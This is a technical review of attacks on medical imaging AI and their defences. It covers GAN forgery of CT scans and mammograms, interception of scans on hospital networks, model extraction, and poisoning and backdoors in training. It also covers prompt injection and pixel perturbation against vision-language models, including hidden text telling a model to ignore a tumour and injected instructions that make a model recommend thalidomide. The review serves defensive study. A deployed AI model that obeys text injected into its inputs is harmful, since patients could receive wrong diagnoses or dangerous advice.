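A better test is to show both versions to radiologists, separately and without telling them which is which. Suppose six out of ten report the nodule on the original. If six also report it on the altered scan but the model no longer does, the alteration is an adversarial example. If none report it on the altered scan, the alteration is a forgery. If three do, the attacker has removed part of the evidence, and the case lies in between. A hospital will rarely have ten radiologists to spare for one altered scan, but it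 can keep both versions and ask another radiologist to read them.

### Lung nodules added and removed

*CT-GAN* is named after a program that researchers in Israel wrote to add lung nodules to CT scans and remove them. The program uses generative adversarial networks, in which one network, the generator, produces artificial images and another, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real ones. The two train against each other until the generator's images are hard to distinguish from real ones.

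The program alters a scan without a human operator. It cuts a small cube out of the lung image, blanks the centre, uses a generator to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue, and puts the cube back. The researchers trained one generator to add large nodules, using altered copies of 169 nodules between 10 and 16 mm across. They trained another on harmless spots under 3 mm, so it fills the gap with tissue that looks healthy.

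Pasting in a real nodule from another patient works much worse. One radiologist recognised all ten scans with pasted nodules as fakes because airways ended abruptly at the edge of the pasted area and the image noise did not match. The radiologist also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

In the main experiment, three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read 80 scans without knowing that any had been altered. The researchers had added nodules to 30 scans, removed every nodule from another 30 and left 20 untouched, half of which showed cancer. They then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to look for tampering in 20 more scans, five of each kind.

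The paper gives two sets of figures for how often the attack succeeded:

| | Added nodules | Removed nodules |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning, in the results | 99.2% | 95.8% |
| Before the warning, in the introduction | 99% | 94% |
| After the warning, in the results | 70% | 90% |
| After the warning, in the introduction | 60% | 87% |

The paper's counts for each patient only partly match its figures from before the warning. By those counts, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added nodules (98.9%) and found none in 81 of 90 readings of scans with removed nodules (90%). The reported 99.2% for added nodules matches the counts only if the AI reader is included, and the reported 95.8% for removed nodules does not match with or without it. The radiologists made one error in 60 readings of untouched scans, so a lack of skill does not explain the results.

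The warning helped the radiologists find added nodules, partly because one of them noticed a pattern that revealed several. It helped little with removed nodules. The three radiologists recognised 2 of 30 places where a nodule had been removed, and wrongly suspected a removal at 5 of 23 untouched places. This is unsurprising, since a removed nodule leaves only traces of the editing to find. The percentages after the warning are rough because they come from just 20 scans, but no radiologist came close to detecting removals reliably.

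The radiologists agreed that all of the added nodules called for follow-up, and that a third called for immediate surgery or a biopsy.

The AI reader was the lung cancer model that had won the $1 million 2017 Kaggle Data Science Bowl. According to the paper's text, the attack fooled it completely, but the paper's table shows a slightly lower success rate. The model reported cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules, but also in 4 of the 30 from which the researchers had removed nodules, so removal succeeded in 26 cases (87%). The model therefore did about as badly as the radiologists. Because the model is old, the result does not give an error rate for current products. There is little reason to expect a more accurate model to resist the attack, though, because it would also take a convincing forgery as real.

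### Forged mammograms and X-rays

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested forged mammograms on an AI model and on radiologists. They used 4,346 images from 1,284 women in Pittsburgh, 366 of whom had breast cancer confirmed by biopsy. They trained a model to recognise cancer and two generators to alter images, one to insert cancerous tissue and the other to remove it.

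The model's performance was modest even without an attack. On 438 test images, it had an AUC of 0.82 and correctly classified 44 of the 74 images with cancer, missing 40%, and 319 of the 364 without. The researchers then gave it forged versions of the 363 images it had classified correctly. Removing the cancer changed the model's classification for 42 of 44 images (95.5%), and inserting one changed it for 209 of 319 (65.5%). Overall, the forgeries succeeded in 251 of 363 cases (69.1%).

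When the researchers scored the model by what the forged images appeared to show, its AUC was 0.94. It separated forged cancers from forged healthy breasts better than real ones. The model classified the forged images largely by how they looked, so training it to withstand tiny pixel changes would not have prevented the errors. Zhou and colleagues describe the model as fooled, which is accurate from the patient's point of view.

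Five breast imaging specialists then tried to tell real images from forged ones, without making a diagnosis. They first viewed 100 images they knew were real, then 100 more real images without being told they were real. Next, they judged a mixed set of 436 images, half of them forged. The researchers then showed them 100 examples, each with a real image, its forged version and the difference between the two. Finally, the specialists judged 440 new images, half of them forged. The table shows the share of images they identified correctly in the mixed sets, before and after seeing the examples.

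| Reader (years of experience) | Forged, before | Forged, after | Real, before | Real, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The examples clearly helped only Reader 3. Reader 2 found more forgeries but rejected more genuine images, and the least experienced reader got worse at finding forgeries. The two readers who spent the most time on the mixed sets were the least accurate overall. In the set of 100 real images that the readers had not been told about, three of the five failed to recognise at least 40% as real.

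The experiment's conditions differed from those of clinical work. For technical reasons, the images had only about half the original resolution in each direction, which may have made some real images look odd. The readers also had no earlier mammograms or clinical notes. Zhou and colleagues point out that such records can expose an image from a different patient, though they help less when the attacker alters only one spot in the patient's own image.

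Half of the images in the mixed sets were forged, but in a hospital almost none would be. Suppose 10 of 10,000 mammograms are forgeries and every image goes to a reader who performs as Reader 4 did after the examples. This reader would find 7 of the 10 but also raise about 500 false alarms, so only 1.4% of the alarms would be correct. A hospital could not investigate 500 genuine mammograms to find seven forged ones, so looking for forgeries by eye makes sense only when there is another reason for suspicion.

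Mangaokar and colleagues extended forgery to diseases whose signs spread across an image. CT-GAN fills in one small region, which suits a nodule but not the scattered damage of diabetic retinopathy. Their program, Jekyll, alters the whole image to show the disease while keeping the features that a doctor or software could use to recognise the patient. They added an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs to chest X-rays, and retinopathy to retinal photographs. The program learns from public image collections and needs only one image of the victim.

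In the scenario Mangaokar and colleagues describe, the attacker deletes the original image, so nobody can compare it with the fake. The program preserves the patient's features, so the fake also passes if a doctor compares it with earlier images to check that they show the same person. The program can also make the false disease progress from one visit to the next, as a real one would. The researchers report that medical professionals took the added diseases for real and could not tell the fake images from real ones. Detectors trained on examples of the fakes worked very well until the researchers modified the program to evade them.

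### Encrypted transport

To forge a scan, an attacker must reach it between the scanner and the reader. *CT-GAN* tested whether this was possible in one hospital's radiology department, with the hospital's permission. The researchers covertly placed a small device between a CT scanner's workstation and the hospital network, then scanned a medical dummy and captured the images in transit. Within ten minutes, they had also collected the user names and passwords of more than 27 staff members, which other hospital systems were sending unencrypted. The test did not touch any patient's scan.

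The dummy's scan crossed the network twice. One copy went unencrypted to an internal viewing service. The other went to the archive over TLS, the protocol that also protects websites, but the researchers could read its contents too. The paper does not explain why. TLS 1.2, the version in use, has modes that protect a message against changes but leave it readable, so being able to read the second copy does not prove that an attacker could have altered it. A hospital still has to test its encryption, because turning on TLS does not guarantee that scans are unreadable in transit.

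When TLS is configured correctly, the two systems first agree on secret keys, and at least one of them proves its identity with a certificate. They then encrypt each message and attach a value that no one can compute without the key. If the message is changed on the way, the value no longer matches and the recipient rejects the message. A device like the one in the test would then intercept only unreadable data and could not alter it unnoticed. Both the scanner and the archive need certificates, because if only the archive has one, any computer on the network can still pose as a scanner.

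TLS protects a scan only while it travels between two systems. The archive and the routing server that selects scans for the model each decrypt the file on arrival. If an administrator replaces a stored image, TLS will deliver the false image to the radiologist without warning.

Hospitals have been slow to use even this protection. In 2019, a PACS supplier with more than 2,000 installations told the *CT-GAN* researchers that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". Many departments still had old scanners and databases that could not use encryption, and some assumed that a network without a direct internet connection did not need it. The search by Yaben and colleagues in January 2026 suggests that the problem persists at least in systems that anyone can reach from the internet, but such searches cannot cover systems inside hospital networks.

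A hospital can find out before buying whether a product supports encryption. Health Imaging's *Medical imaging group calls for PACS security checks* refers buyers to a standard form, the Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security, in which the maker lists the product's security features. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports on newer cybersecurity guidelines for the whole imaging department from the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine.

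### What a signature on an image proves

A digital signature stays with the file, so it also protects a scan in storage. *CT-GAN* calls signing by the scanner the best way to detect this kind of tampering.

The scanner first computes a hash of the image, which is a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one. The scanner then signs the hash with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature s later:

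$$s = \text{Sign}(k_{private}, H(m)) \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{public}, H(m'), s)$$

Here m is the image when it was signed, m′ is the image the radiologist or model receives, and H is the hash function. The check succeeds only if the two hashes are equal, which in practice means that m′ is identical to m.

A DICOM signature covers a chosen list of fields. If it covers the pixels but not the patient's name, an attacker can attach a genuine scan to another patient without invalidating the signature. If it covers every field, correcting a misspelt name invalidates it, and someone has to sign the file again. Lossy compression also invalidates the signature because it changes the pixels.

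A valid signature proves that the signed fields have not changed since someone with the private key signed them. The device in the hospital test was connected behind the scanner's workstation, so a signature would have exposed any alteration it made. But a signature does not prove that the image was accurate when it was signed. If malicious software on the workstation adds a nodule before signing, the scanner signs the forgery, and every later signature check succeeds. This is a realistic concern because scanners rarely receive software updates and researchers have found known security flaws in their workstations. A signature also does not help if the technologist picked the wrong patient or the attacker has stolen the private key.

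An attacker could also delete the signature, so the viewing software would have to raise an alarm when one is missing. But while some older scanners do not sign their images, an unsigned scan looks normal. A hospital that introduces signatures one scanner at a time can avoid this by keeping a list of the scanners that already sign.

The inference component also has to check the signature on its own copy of the file. Otherwise, someone can alter that copy undetected, even if the radiologist's viewer verifies the archived one. The component should check the file before converting it, since conversion changes the pixels.

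The DICOM standard has long provided for signatures, but it is unclear how widely hospitals use them today. *CT-GAN* reported in 2019 that its research team knew of PACS suppliers that offered the feature but had not seen it in use in any PACS. This is one team's observation from seven years ago, so a hospital should ask its own supplier.

The same researchers also considered digital watermarks, hidden signals in the pixels that tampering would damage. A watermark can show which part of the image someone changed, but it adds noise that could interfere with the diagnosis. The researchers found no medical product that used one.

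### Comparison with the scanner's original

Without signatures, the hospital can compare hashes of the archived scan and the copy on the scanner to check whether the files are identical. If they are not, staff can subtract one image from the other. A difference confined to one small region of the lung, with no matching entry in the correction log, suggests a forged nodule. A difference spread evenly over the image is more likely to come from compression.

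The comparison has the same weak point as a signature, because an attacker who controls the workstation can alter both copies. It must also be done soon after the scan, since scanners have limited storage and delete older images. A hospital can solve the storage problem by saving only the hash of each scan, on a separate server that PACS administrators cannot write to. The hospital can then detect a change, but it cannot restore the original image from the hash.

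The most direct way to check a suspicious finding that would lead to surgery is to scan the patient again on a different machine. A forged nodule will not appear on the new scan unless the attacker has access to that machine too. The second scan exposes the patient to more radiation, so this check makes sense only for individual cases. It also doesn't help a patient whose real nodule has been erased from the first scan, because nobody has a reason to order a second.

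### The IntelePACS recall

An attacker who takes over an administrator's account in the archive needs no device on the network. In *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*, Yesil (2026) reported on 9 November that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had issued a Class 2 recall for IntelePACS, an image archive from the Canadian company Intelerad. According to Yesil, attackers could exploit a flaw to hijack an administrator's logged-in session, then change or delete study data and lock out legitimate users. Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access while it worked on a software update.

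The recall concerned the archive, not a diagnostic model, and Yesil mentions no case in which anyone used the flaw against a hospital. Yesil's post is a short secondary account that gives no recall number and does not say which versions have the flaw, so a hospital that runs IntelePACS would need to get these details from the FDA's notice or from Intelerad. This recall is separate from the earlier one in the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall IntelePACS Image fusion module* (2025), which Intelerad initiated in February 2025 for a different problem.

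Two years earlier, Intelerad's *Data Security in Medical Imaging* (2024) had listed automatic logout after inactivity, session identifiers that are hard to guess, and encryption of session data as protections against session hijacking. If Yesil's account is correct, the flaw existed despite these features or in a place they did not cover. A list of features in a brochure is therefore weak evidence that an archive is secure.

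Other imaging servers have had comparable faults. SecurityWeek reports that versions of Orthanc, a medical image server, before 1.5.8 did not require a password by default when someone enabled remote access, so an outsider could read or change records. A security researcher had seen 615 Orthanc servers on the public internet. AuntMinnie's *Philips issues Vue PACS security advisory* covers flaws in a Philips archive that could also affect its data integrity. Philips had received no reports of exploitation or harm to patients.

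An attacker who hijacked a session in the archive could not alter a signed scan without invalidating its signature, because the private key is on the scanner, not in the archive. The attacker could still delete scans, so the hospital needs a separate list of the scans that should exist to detect deletions, and a backup that the archive's administrators cannot erase to restore the missing scans.

### The model file

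Replacing the model file affects every patient at once. The basic check is to compute the hash of the installed file and compare it with the hash the manufacturer published. The comparison is useless if the file and the published hash come from the same server, because an attacker who replaces the file there can replace the hash as well.

A signed release avoids this problem. The manufacturer signs the file's hash with its private key, and the hospital's software verifies the signature with a public key that it received earlier by another route. An attacker on the download server then cannot pass off a changed file as genuine. However, an older release with errors the manufacturer has since corrected would still carry a valid signature, so the software should also check the version number.

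The signature must cover everything that affects the answer. If it covers only the model's parameters, someone can still raise the operating threshold or alter the program that converts the scan. When a hospital may set its own threshold, the hospital has to record and sign that value, because the manufacturer cannot. The software should also check the signature every time it loads the model, before opening the file, because some common model file formats can contain code that runs on loading.

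All of these checks run on the server, so an attacker who controls it can make it report success regardless of the result. Hardware attestation moves part of the check to a security chip. As the server starts, the chip records the hash of each program, and it can later record the hash of the model file too. A separate computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with its record. The random number stops the server from replying with a record from before the attack. The separate computer then compares the hashes with the expected ones.

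Attestation shows which files the server loaded, but it can't rule out later changes to the model in memory, and it requires trust in the chip and its maker. It lets a hospital check a cloud server that its staff never see. For a server on the hospital's own premises, a signed release and tight control over administrator accounts may be enough.

None of these checks detects a backdoor that was already in the model when the manufacturer signed it. The manufacturer may not know about the backdoor if it built its product on a general model from another supplier.

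In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) combined findings from 41 security studies with eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare AI. They conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned training examples can be enough to compromise a model, usually with a success rate of at least 60%, and that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share of the training data. In a collection of a million images, 250 poisoned ones would make up 0.025%, and a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them.

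In one scenario described by Abtahi and colleagues, an attacker poisons a general medical model at the company that trains it, and the fault spreads to the 50 to 200 institutions that use the model. They estimate that detection would take more than a year. They present this as a projection and rate their confidence in it as medium. Their estimates of detection time deserve particular caution because they come from modelling, not from observed attacks.

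As a countermeasure, Abtahi and colleagues propose running several models on the same cases, either older versions of the product or products from other suppliers, and having radiologists review the cases on which the models disagree. A backdoor in one product would show up as disagreement. If the products share the same poisoned base model, however, they may all make the same error and so not disagree. The comparison also won't reveal a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. They describe the proposal as unvalidated and have not assessed its cost.

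A hospital therefore depends on the manufacturer to know where its training data and base model came from. The hospital can ask for that information in the purchase contract, along with the right to be told of any later doubts about the data.

### The interface

Other systems send scans to the model and collect its results through the interface. DICOM systems traditionally identify themselves with a short name that any other system can also use, so the interface should require a certificate from each sender. It should also authenticate the results it returns, because an attacker who can send a false "no bleed" result to the worklist doesn't need to tamper with the scan or the model. If the inference component signs each result together with the scan's identifier, the worklist software can reject forged results and genuine ones that belong to another scan.

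Authentication does not stop a legitimate user from copying the model. The linear model from the discussion of pixel changes, which turns a logit z into a probability p, shows how model extraction works in the simplest case. An attacker who receives the exact probability can recover the logit:

$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{50176}x_{50176} + b$$

The attacker knows every pixel value x, so the only unknowns are the 50,176 weights w and the constant b. Each query gives one equation. With 50,177 suitably different images, the attacker can solve for them all and copy the model exactly.

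This takes about 14 hours at one query per second, but more than eight months if the interface accepts only 200 scans a day. A deep network has no such simple solution, so the attacker trains an imitation on the recorded answers. The number of queries needed then depends on the task and on how closely the imitation has to match, but a daily limit still slows the attacker.

An attacker may have several accounts, so the interface should limit the total number of scans across all accounts as well as the number from each one. However, after a serious traffic accident, a hospital department may send far more head CTs than usual, and refusing the excess would delay the diagnosis of bleeds. When a known scanner exceeds the limit, it is safer for the interface to keep accepting its scans and alert an administrator, and to enforce a hard limit only for other senders.

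The pattern of queries can also reveal extraction. An attacker who wants to learn the most from each query tends to send many near-identical images or images that do not look like scans, while a hospital's own queries contain scans of different patients. Every real scan also belongs to an order, so the interface can compare each request with the radiology department's order list and flag those without a match. Public online services have no such list to check against. An attacker who slowly submits ordinary scans with valid orders would pass both checks, but would need far more time and extensive access to the hospital's systems.

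Query limits protect the manufacturer's model from copying and slow down trial-and-error attacks. They do not stop an attacker who prepares altered images on a surrogate model without querying the target beforehand. A hospital has to rely on the checks on the image file against those images.

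## Attacks on models that read both images and text

A vision-language model takes in images and text together and answers in text. It can draft a radiology report, compare a scan with earlier findings or answer a doctor's question about an image. Small changes to the pixels can mislead it, as they mislead a classifier. It also follows written instructions, so an attacker who gets text into its input can try to instruct it.

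### Commands and patient data in one sequence

The model cuts the image into patches and the text into short pieces called tokens, converts both into lists of numbers and processes them together. It then writes its answer one token at a time. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, treat the probability of an answer y as a product with one factor for each token. Written out, it is

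$$P(y) = P(y_1 \mid I, x) \cdot P(y_2 \mid I, x, y_1) \cdots P(y_M \mid I, x, y_1, \ldots, y_{M-1})$$

Here I is the image, x is the text, and y_1 to y_M are the tokens of the answer in order. In a hospital product, x may hold the maker's instructions, the doctor's question, an earlier report and documents the software looked up. The formula has no separate term for commands. Makers train their models to prioritize some parts of the text, but other text can override this learned tendency. A head-CT classifier returns only a score, so it cannot carry out an instruction written on the scan.

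In prompt injection, an attacker adds text to the input, and the model treats that text as an instruction. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of language models in health systems, distinguishes this from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get around the model's safeguards. When the injected text is in a scan, the user is usually a victim who doesn't know it is there.

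Suppose a doctor asks a model to describe a liver CT that shows a tumour. An attacker could add small text in the margin telling the model to call the liver healthy, which is prompt injection, or compute slight changes to thousands of pixels so that the model overlooks the tumour, which is a pixel perturbation. The doctor could also mistakenly ask why the liver looks normal, which is misleading but not an attack. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* lists misleading prompts separately from adversarial ones. All three can produce the same wrong report, but the hospital has reason to look for an intruder only in the first two cases.

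An attacker can insert the text at several points. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, point out that hospitals receive scans from outside practices on CDs or through servers with varying protection. They add that a malicious browser extension could change a doctor's prompt before it leaves the computer. A scanner's signature would expose text added to the scan later, but it does not cover the prompt. TLS does not stop the extension either, because the extension changes the prompt before encryption.

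Attackers can also tamper with the documents a model retrieves. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who adds false image-text pairs to the collection from which a medical system retrieves reference material. A doctor who sees only the final answer would not know that a false document had influenced it.

### Hidden text in images of tumours

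Clusmann and colleagues used 18 images of confirmed cancers, three from each of six kinds of examination: CT, MRI and ultrasound of the liver, skin photographs, endoscopy and tissue slides. They asked four models to describe the images and made 594 attacks by adding an instruction to ignore the tumour. They placed the instruction in the prompt, in the image itself or in another image shown just before it. They measured harm as the share of answers that missed the tumour.

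| | Missed without attack | Missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The injection raised the miss rate of every model, but these were general-purpose models that read medical images poorly even without it. Every image showed a tumour, so the experiment could not test whether injected text makes a model report cancer in a healthy patient. The researchers also repeated each query three times, which provided more data on these 18 images but none on other patients.

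Faint or tiny text worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Low contrast reduced the miss rate from 69% to 14% on Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, perhaps because these models could not read the text reliably. If so, improving a model's ability to read small print also makes hidden text more effective, unless the developer trains the model to disregard it.

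### False medical advice in conversation

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested attacks that used only text. They simulated 216 conversations between a patient and one of three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In half of them, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's third message. Some steered the model towards an unsuitable remedy that fitted the patient's story, and others cited invented studies or guidelines that favoured a dangerous drug.

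The attack counted as successful if the model's next answer recommended the unsafe treatment. This happened in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. The two models from OpenAI and Google gave the unsafe advice in every attacked conversation, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36. Two turns later, the models still recommended the unsafe treatment in 75 of the 108 conversations.

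Five clinicians graded the 12 scenarios by potential harm. Lee and colleagues report that attacks succeeded in 33 of 36 conversations with extremely high potential harm, such as thalidomide for a pregnant patient, and in 42 of 45 with high potential harm. They seem to have swapped the two results, because their list grades five scenarios as extremely high, which at nine conversations each makes 45. Correcting this would raise the success rate for the extremely high group only from 91.7% to 93.3%.

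In October 2025 the researchers repeated the thalidomide scenario on larger models, this time with the hidden text in the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in five of five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. None of the three recommended it without the attack. The larger models were clearly vulnerable, but five runs of one scenario are too few to estimate a precise rate, since five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 50%.

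### Overlays on surgical video

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 short clips from operations and colonoscopies. The models had to spot bleeding, polyps or forgotten objects, name the phase of the operation, or rate the surgeon's work. The researchers either added a false sentence to the question or laid a false status message over the video, as if another detection system had already found the answer. The table shows the share of correct answers.

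| | No attack | False sentence | Overlay in first frame | Overlay throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |

A false message in a single frame of a 30-second clip lowered the accuracy of all four models. The attack also worked on ten clips without bleeding, where an overlay reporting bleeding reduced Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%.

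The sentences and overlays were false evidence, not commands, and the false sentence could just as well have come from a mistaken surgeon. A model that ignored every command in its data could still rely on a forged status message, so teaching a model to tell commands from data is only a partial defence.

### Results on newer models

The makers of the commercial models in Clusmann's and Lee's main experiments have since released newer models. *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare* (Shiroshima and Takemoto, 2025) came closest to repeating the oncology experiment. It also used 18 images of confirmed cancers, three from each of six types of examination. Injection succeeded in 38% of cases on MedGemma, a medical model, 48% on Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% on GPT-5 and 69% on Claude 4.1 Opus.

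In the earlier experiment, the corresponding rates, calculated as the rise in missed tumours, were 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 67% for GPT-4o and 33% for Claude 3 Opus. These rough comparisons show no sign of steady improvement. The newer results come from a conference abstract that does not report miss rates without an attack, so the two studies may have counted success differently.

Shiroshima and Takemoto also tested pixel perturbations, which they computed on surrogate models. These succeeded in 44% of cases on GPT-5 but only 6% on Claude 4 Sonnet, although injection worked almost as well on Claude 4 Sonnet as on GPT-5. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model that resists one attack will resist the other.

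Zhang and colleagues compared model generations more cleanly by testing two Gemini models on the same clips. With the overlay present throughout, the newer model answered 50% correctly and the older one 22%. The newer model's output also sometimes included a warning that the overlay did not match the video. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released models newer than any in these experiments, and the results cannot be assumed to apply to them without a new test.

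### MedFocusLeak

Ghosh and colleagues developed MedFocusLeak, an attack that changes only the background pixels of a medical image. A segmentation program first marks the area that matters for the diagnosis, so that the attack can leave it untouched. The attack then alters the background so that surrogate models represent it numerically much as they would a picture containing a false diagnosis. The changes also draw the surrogates' attention, the weight they give to each part of the image, away from the finding. The attacker needs no access to the target model, because changes developed on the surrogates also work on it.

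The researchers used 1,000 images and six target models. They scored each attack from 0 to 1 by asking GPT-4 how far the model's answer had moved from its answer to the unaltered image. Among general open models, the score was 0.79 on InternVL and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-VL. Among medical models, it was 0.68 on BioMedLlama-Vision and 0.40 on MedVLM-R1. It was 0.48 on the closed models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about 0.40 for the best earlier attack.

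The judge compared two answers with each other and not with the true diagnosis, so a score of 0.48 does not mean that the model misdiagnosed 48% of patients. A change from a wrong answer to a right one could also raise the score. The main results also include no comparison between two answers to the same unaltered image, which would show how much the answers vary on their own.

The claim that nobody can see the changes is also weak. The perturbation budget was 16 grey levels, while one to three were enough against the classifiers described earlier. Three medical interns gave the altered images an average of 3.5 out of 5 for how well they preserved the originals. On that scale, 3 means the changes are noticeable but the image is still readable, and 5 means no visible difference. A smaller budget of 4 grey levels reduced the score on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.48 to 0.33.

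Applying noise and compression filters to the altered images weakened the attack but did not stop it. The score dropped from 0.75 to about 0.51 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision. The researchers did not design the attack to survive these filters, so an attacker who expected them might do better. The test also does not show how much the filters would harm the reading of unaltered scans, in which noise and compression can blur small findings.

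*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* presents another pixel attack, which doesn't need a surrogate's gradients but does need the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens. A maker can withhold these scores from users, as it can withhold a classifier's exact probability. Withholding them would not affect MedFocusLeak, which relies on transfer.

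### Federated training

Federated learning lets several hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient data. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients' data and sends the updated parameters to a central server, which combines them and sends back the result.

In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) simulated this with five hospitals. They started from CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to match pictures with descriptions. They kept its image encoder, which turns an image into numbers, unchanged and trained only the final classification step. Their attacker controlled a computer at one hospital and knew the whole model. The table shows accuracy with a weighted average, the simplest way of combining the updates, and the smallest of three perturbation budgets. TTC and CLIPure are defences that act when the model runs.

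| | Organs on CT | Bowel tissue | Kidney cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.1% | 84.7% | 59.0% |
| PGD | 77.0% | 37.8% | 3.7% |
| PGD, with TTC | 21.0% | 31.3% | 32.1% |
| PGD, with CLIPure | 73.8% | 39.0% | 3.7% |

Keeping the training data private did not prevent the attack, because PGD needs the model's parameters, not its training data. Federated learning sends the parameters to every participating hospital, so an intruder at any one of them gains white-box access. In this case, an outsider could also have downloaded most of the network, since the image encoder was still the public version.

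Leaving the encoder unchanged seems to have caused much of the weakness. With FedBN, a method that keeps some parameters local to each hospital, accuracy on organ CTs under the same attack was 3% when the encoder was unchanged and 96% when the researchers trained all of it. The 96% figure needs testing against a stronger attack, because this one took ten steps of 0.0006 and so could move a pixel by at most 0.006 from its starting point, although the budget was 0.01.

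TTC adds a second change to the image to undo the attacker's, and CLIPure corrects the numbers the encoder produces. Fime and colleagues write that both defences partly restored accuracy, but their own figures for TTC often contradict this. TTC lowered accuracy on organ CTs from 77% to 21%. On kidney cells, accuracy with TTC was exactly 32.07% under all four kinds of attack and all three budgets, which suggests the model gave every image the same label. CLIPure hardly changed the results at this budget. At the largest budget, it raised accuracy on bowel tissue from 12% to 19%, which is still far too low for use.

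*Secure Yet Fragile* (Nussbaum, 2026), a university news item about the study, quotes co-author Ahmed Imteaj warning that a weakness introduced at one hospital can spread to the shared model. A separate experiment, which planted a backdoor during training, is more relevant to this warning than the altered test images, which are no evidence for it because they do not change the model. With simple averaging, the trigger worked almost every time on bowel tissue, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to 19%, so the hospitals would have noticed. With FedProx, which keeps each hospital's updates close to the shared model, the fault was less noticeable. Accuracy on ordinary bowel images stayed at about 76%, and the trigger worked in 51% to 56% of cases.

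### Defences against injected text

Researchers have proposed many more defences than they have tested in medical experiments. None of the defence tests in this section is reported to include an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to get around it. The measured improvements are therefore likely to be overestimates.

**Separating instructions from data.** The software can mark which text is instructions and which is data, such as reports and retrieved documents, and the maker can train the model to obey only the instructions. The medical experiments above did not test this. Clusmann and colleagues tested a simpler defense, an added instruction to answer ethically. It reduced the success rate of injections on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not help the other three models. Even perfect separation would not protect against the false evidence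 in the surgical videos and Lee's invented studies, because the model is supposed to use evidence.

**Removing text from images** is more promising where the hospital knows what text to expect. A CT slice normally contains no letters, so software could blank any that it finds. An ultrasound image often contains measurements, and an X-ray may carry a marker for left or right, so blanking all text would remove information the reader needs. The software would also have to find any text the model can read, however faint. None of the experiments above tested text removal, and it would not stop MedFocusLeak, which adds no readable text.

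Zhang and colleagues showed how difficult it is to remove false text from surgical video. They disguised the false message as an equipment readout of the kind surgeons expect. GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy on clips with bleeding fell from 80% to 50%, as low as with the obvious overlay. A safer design for video would send the model the camera image over an authenticated connection, before any device adds text to it.

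**Filtering inputs and outputs.** An input filter searches for suspicious text before the model runs, and an output filter checks the answer. A fixed rule in the output filter would catch any recommendation of thalidomide in pregnancy, whatever caused it. Lee and colleagues warn that subtler recommendations are hard to distinguish from the model's normal behaviour. A false report of a healthy liver is even harder to detect because it reads like a correct report on a healthy patient.

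Clusmann and colleagues used a second copy of each model as a filter to review the first answer and search the image for malicious content. This did not protect Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The second copy received the same image with the same hidden text, so the text could mislead it too. A filter that never receives the suspect text, such as a separate classifier trained only to find tumours, would not share this weakness, though pixel changes could still mislead it.

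Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring the model's written reasoning for contradictions, such as a description of flowing blood followed by a verdict of no bleeding. However, when they asked for step-by-step reasoning on clips with bleeding in their own tests, the overlay also corrupted the intermediate steps, so the description and verdict could both be wrong without contradicting each other. Under attack, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

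**Restricting what the model may do** limits the damage after a successful injection. If the model receives only the current patient's data at inference, injected text cannot make it reveal another patient's records. If it can draft prescriptions but not send them, a false one must get past a doctor or pharmacist before it reaches the patient. These limits hold even if the attacker knows about them, as long as the surrounding software enforces them; instructions in the prompt are not enough. They don't prevent an injection from making the model write a false "no tumour" in a report, because writing reports is part of its permitted task.

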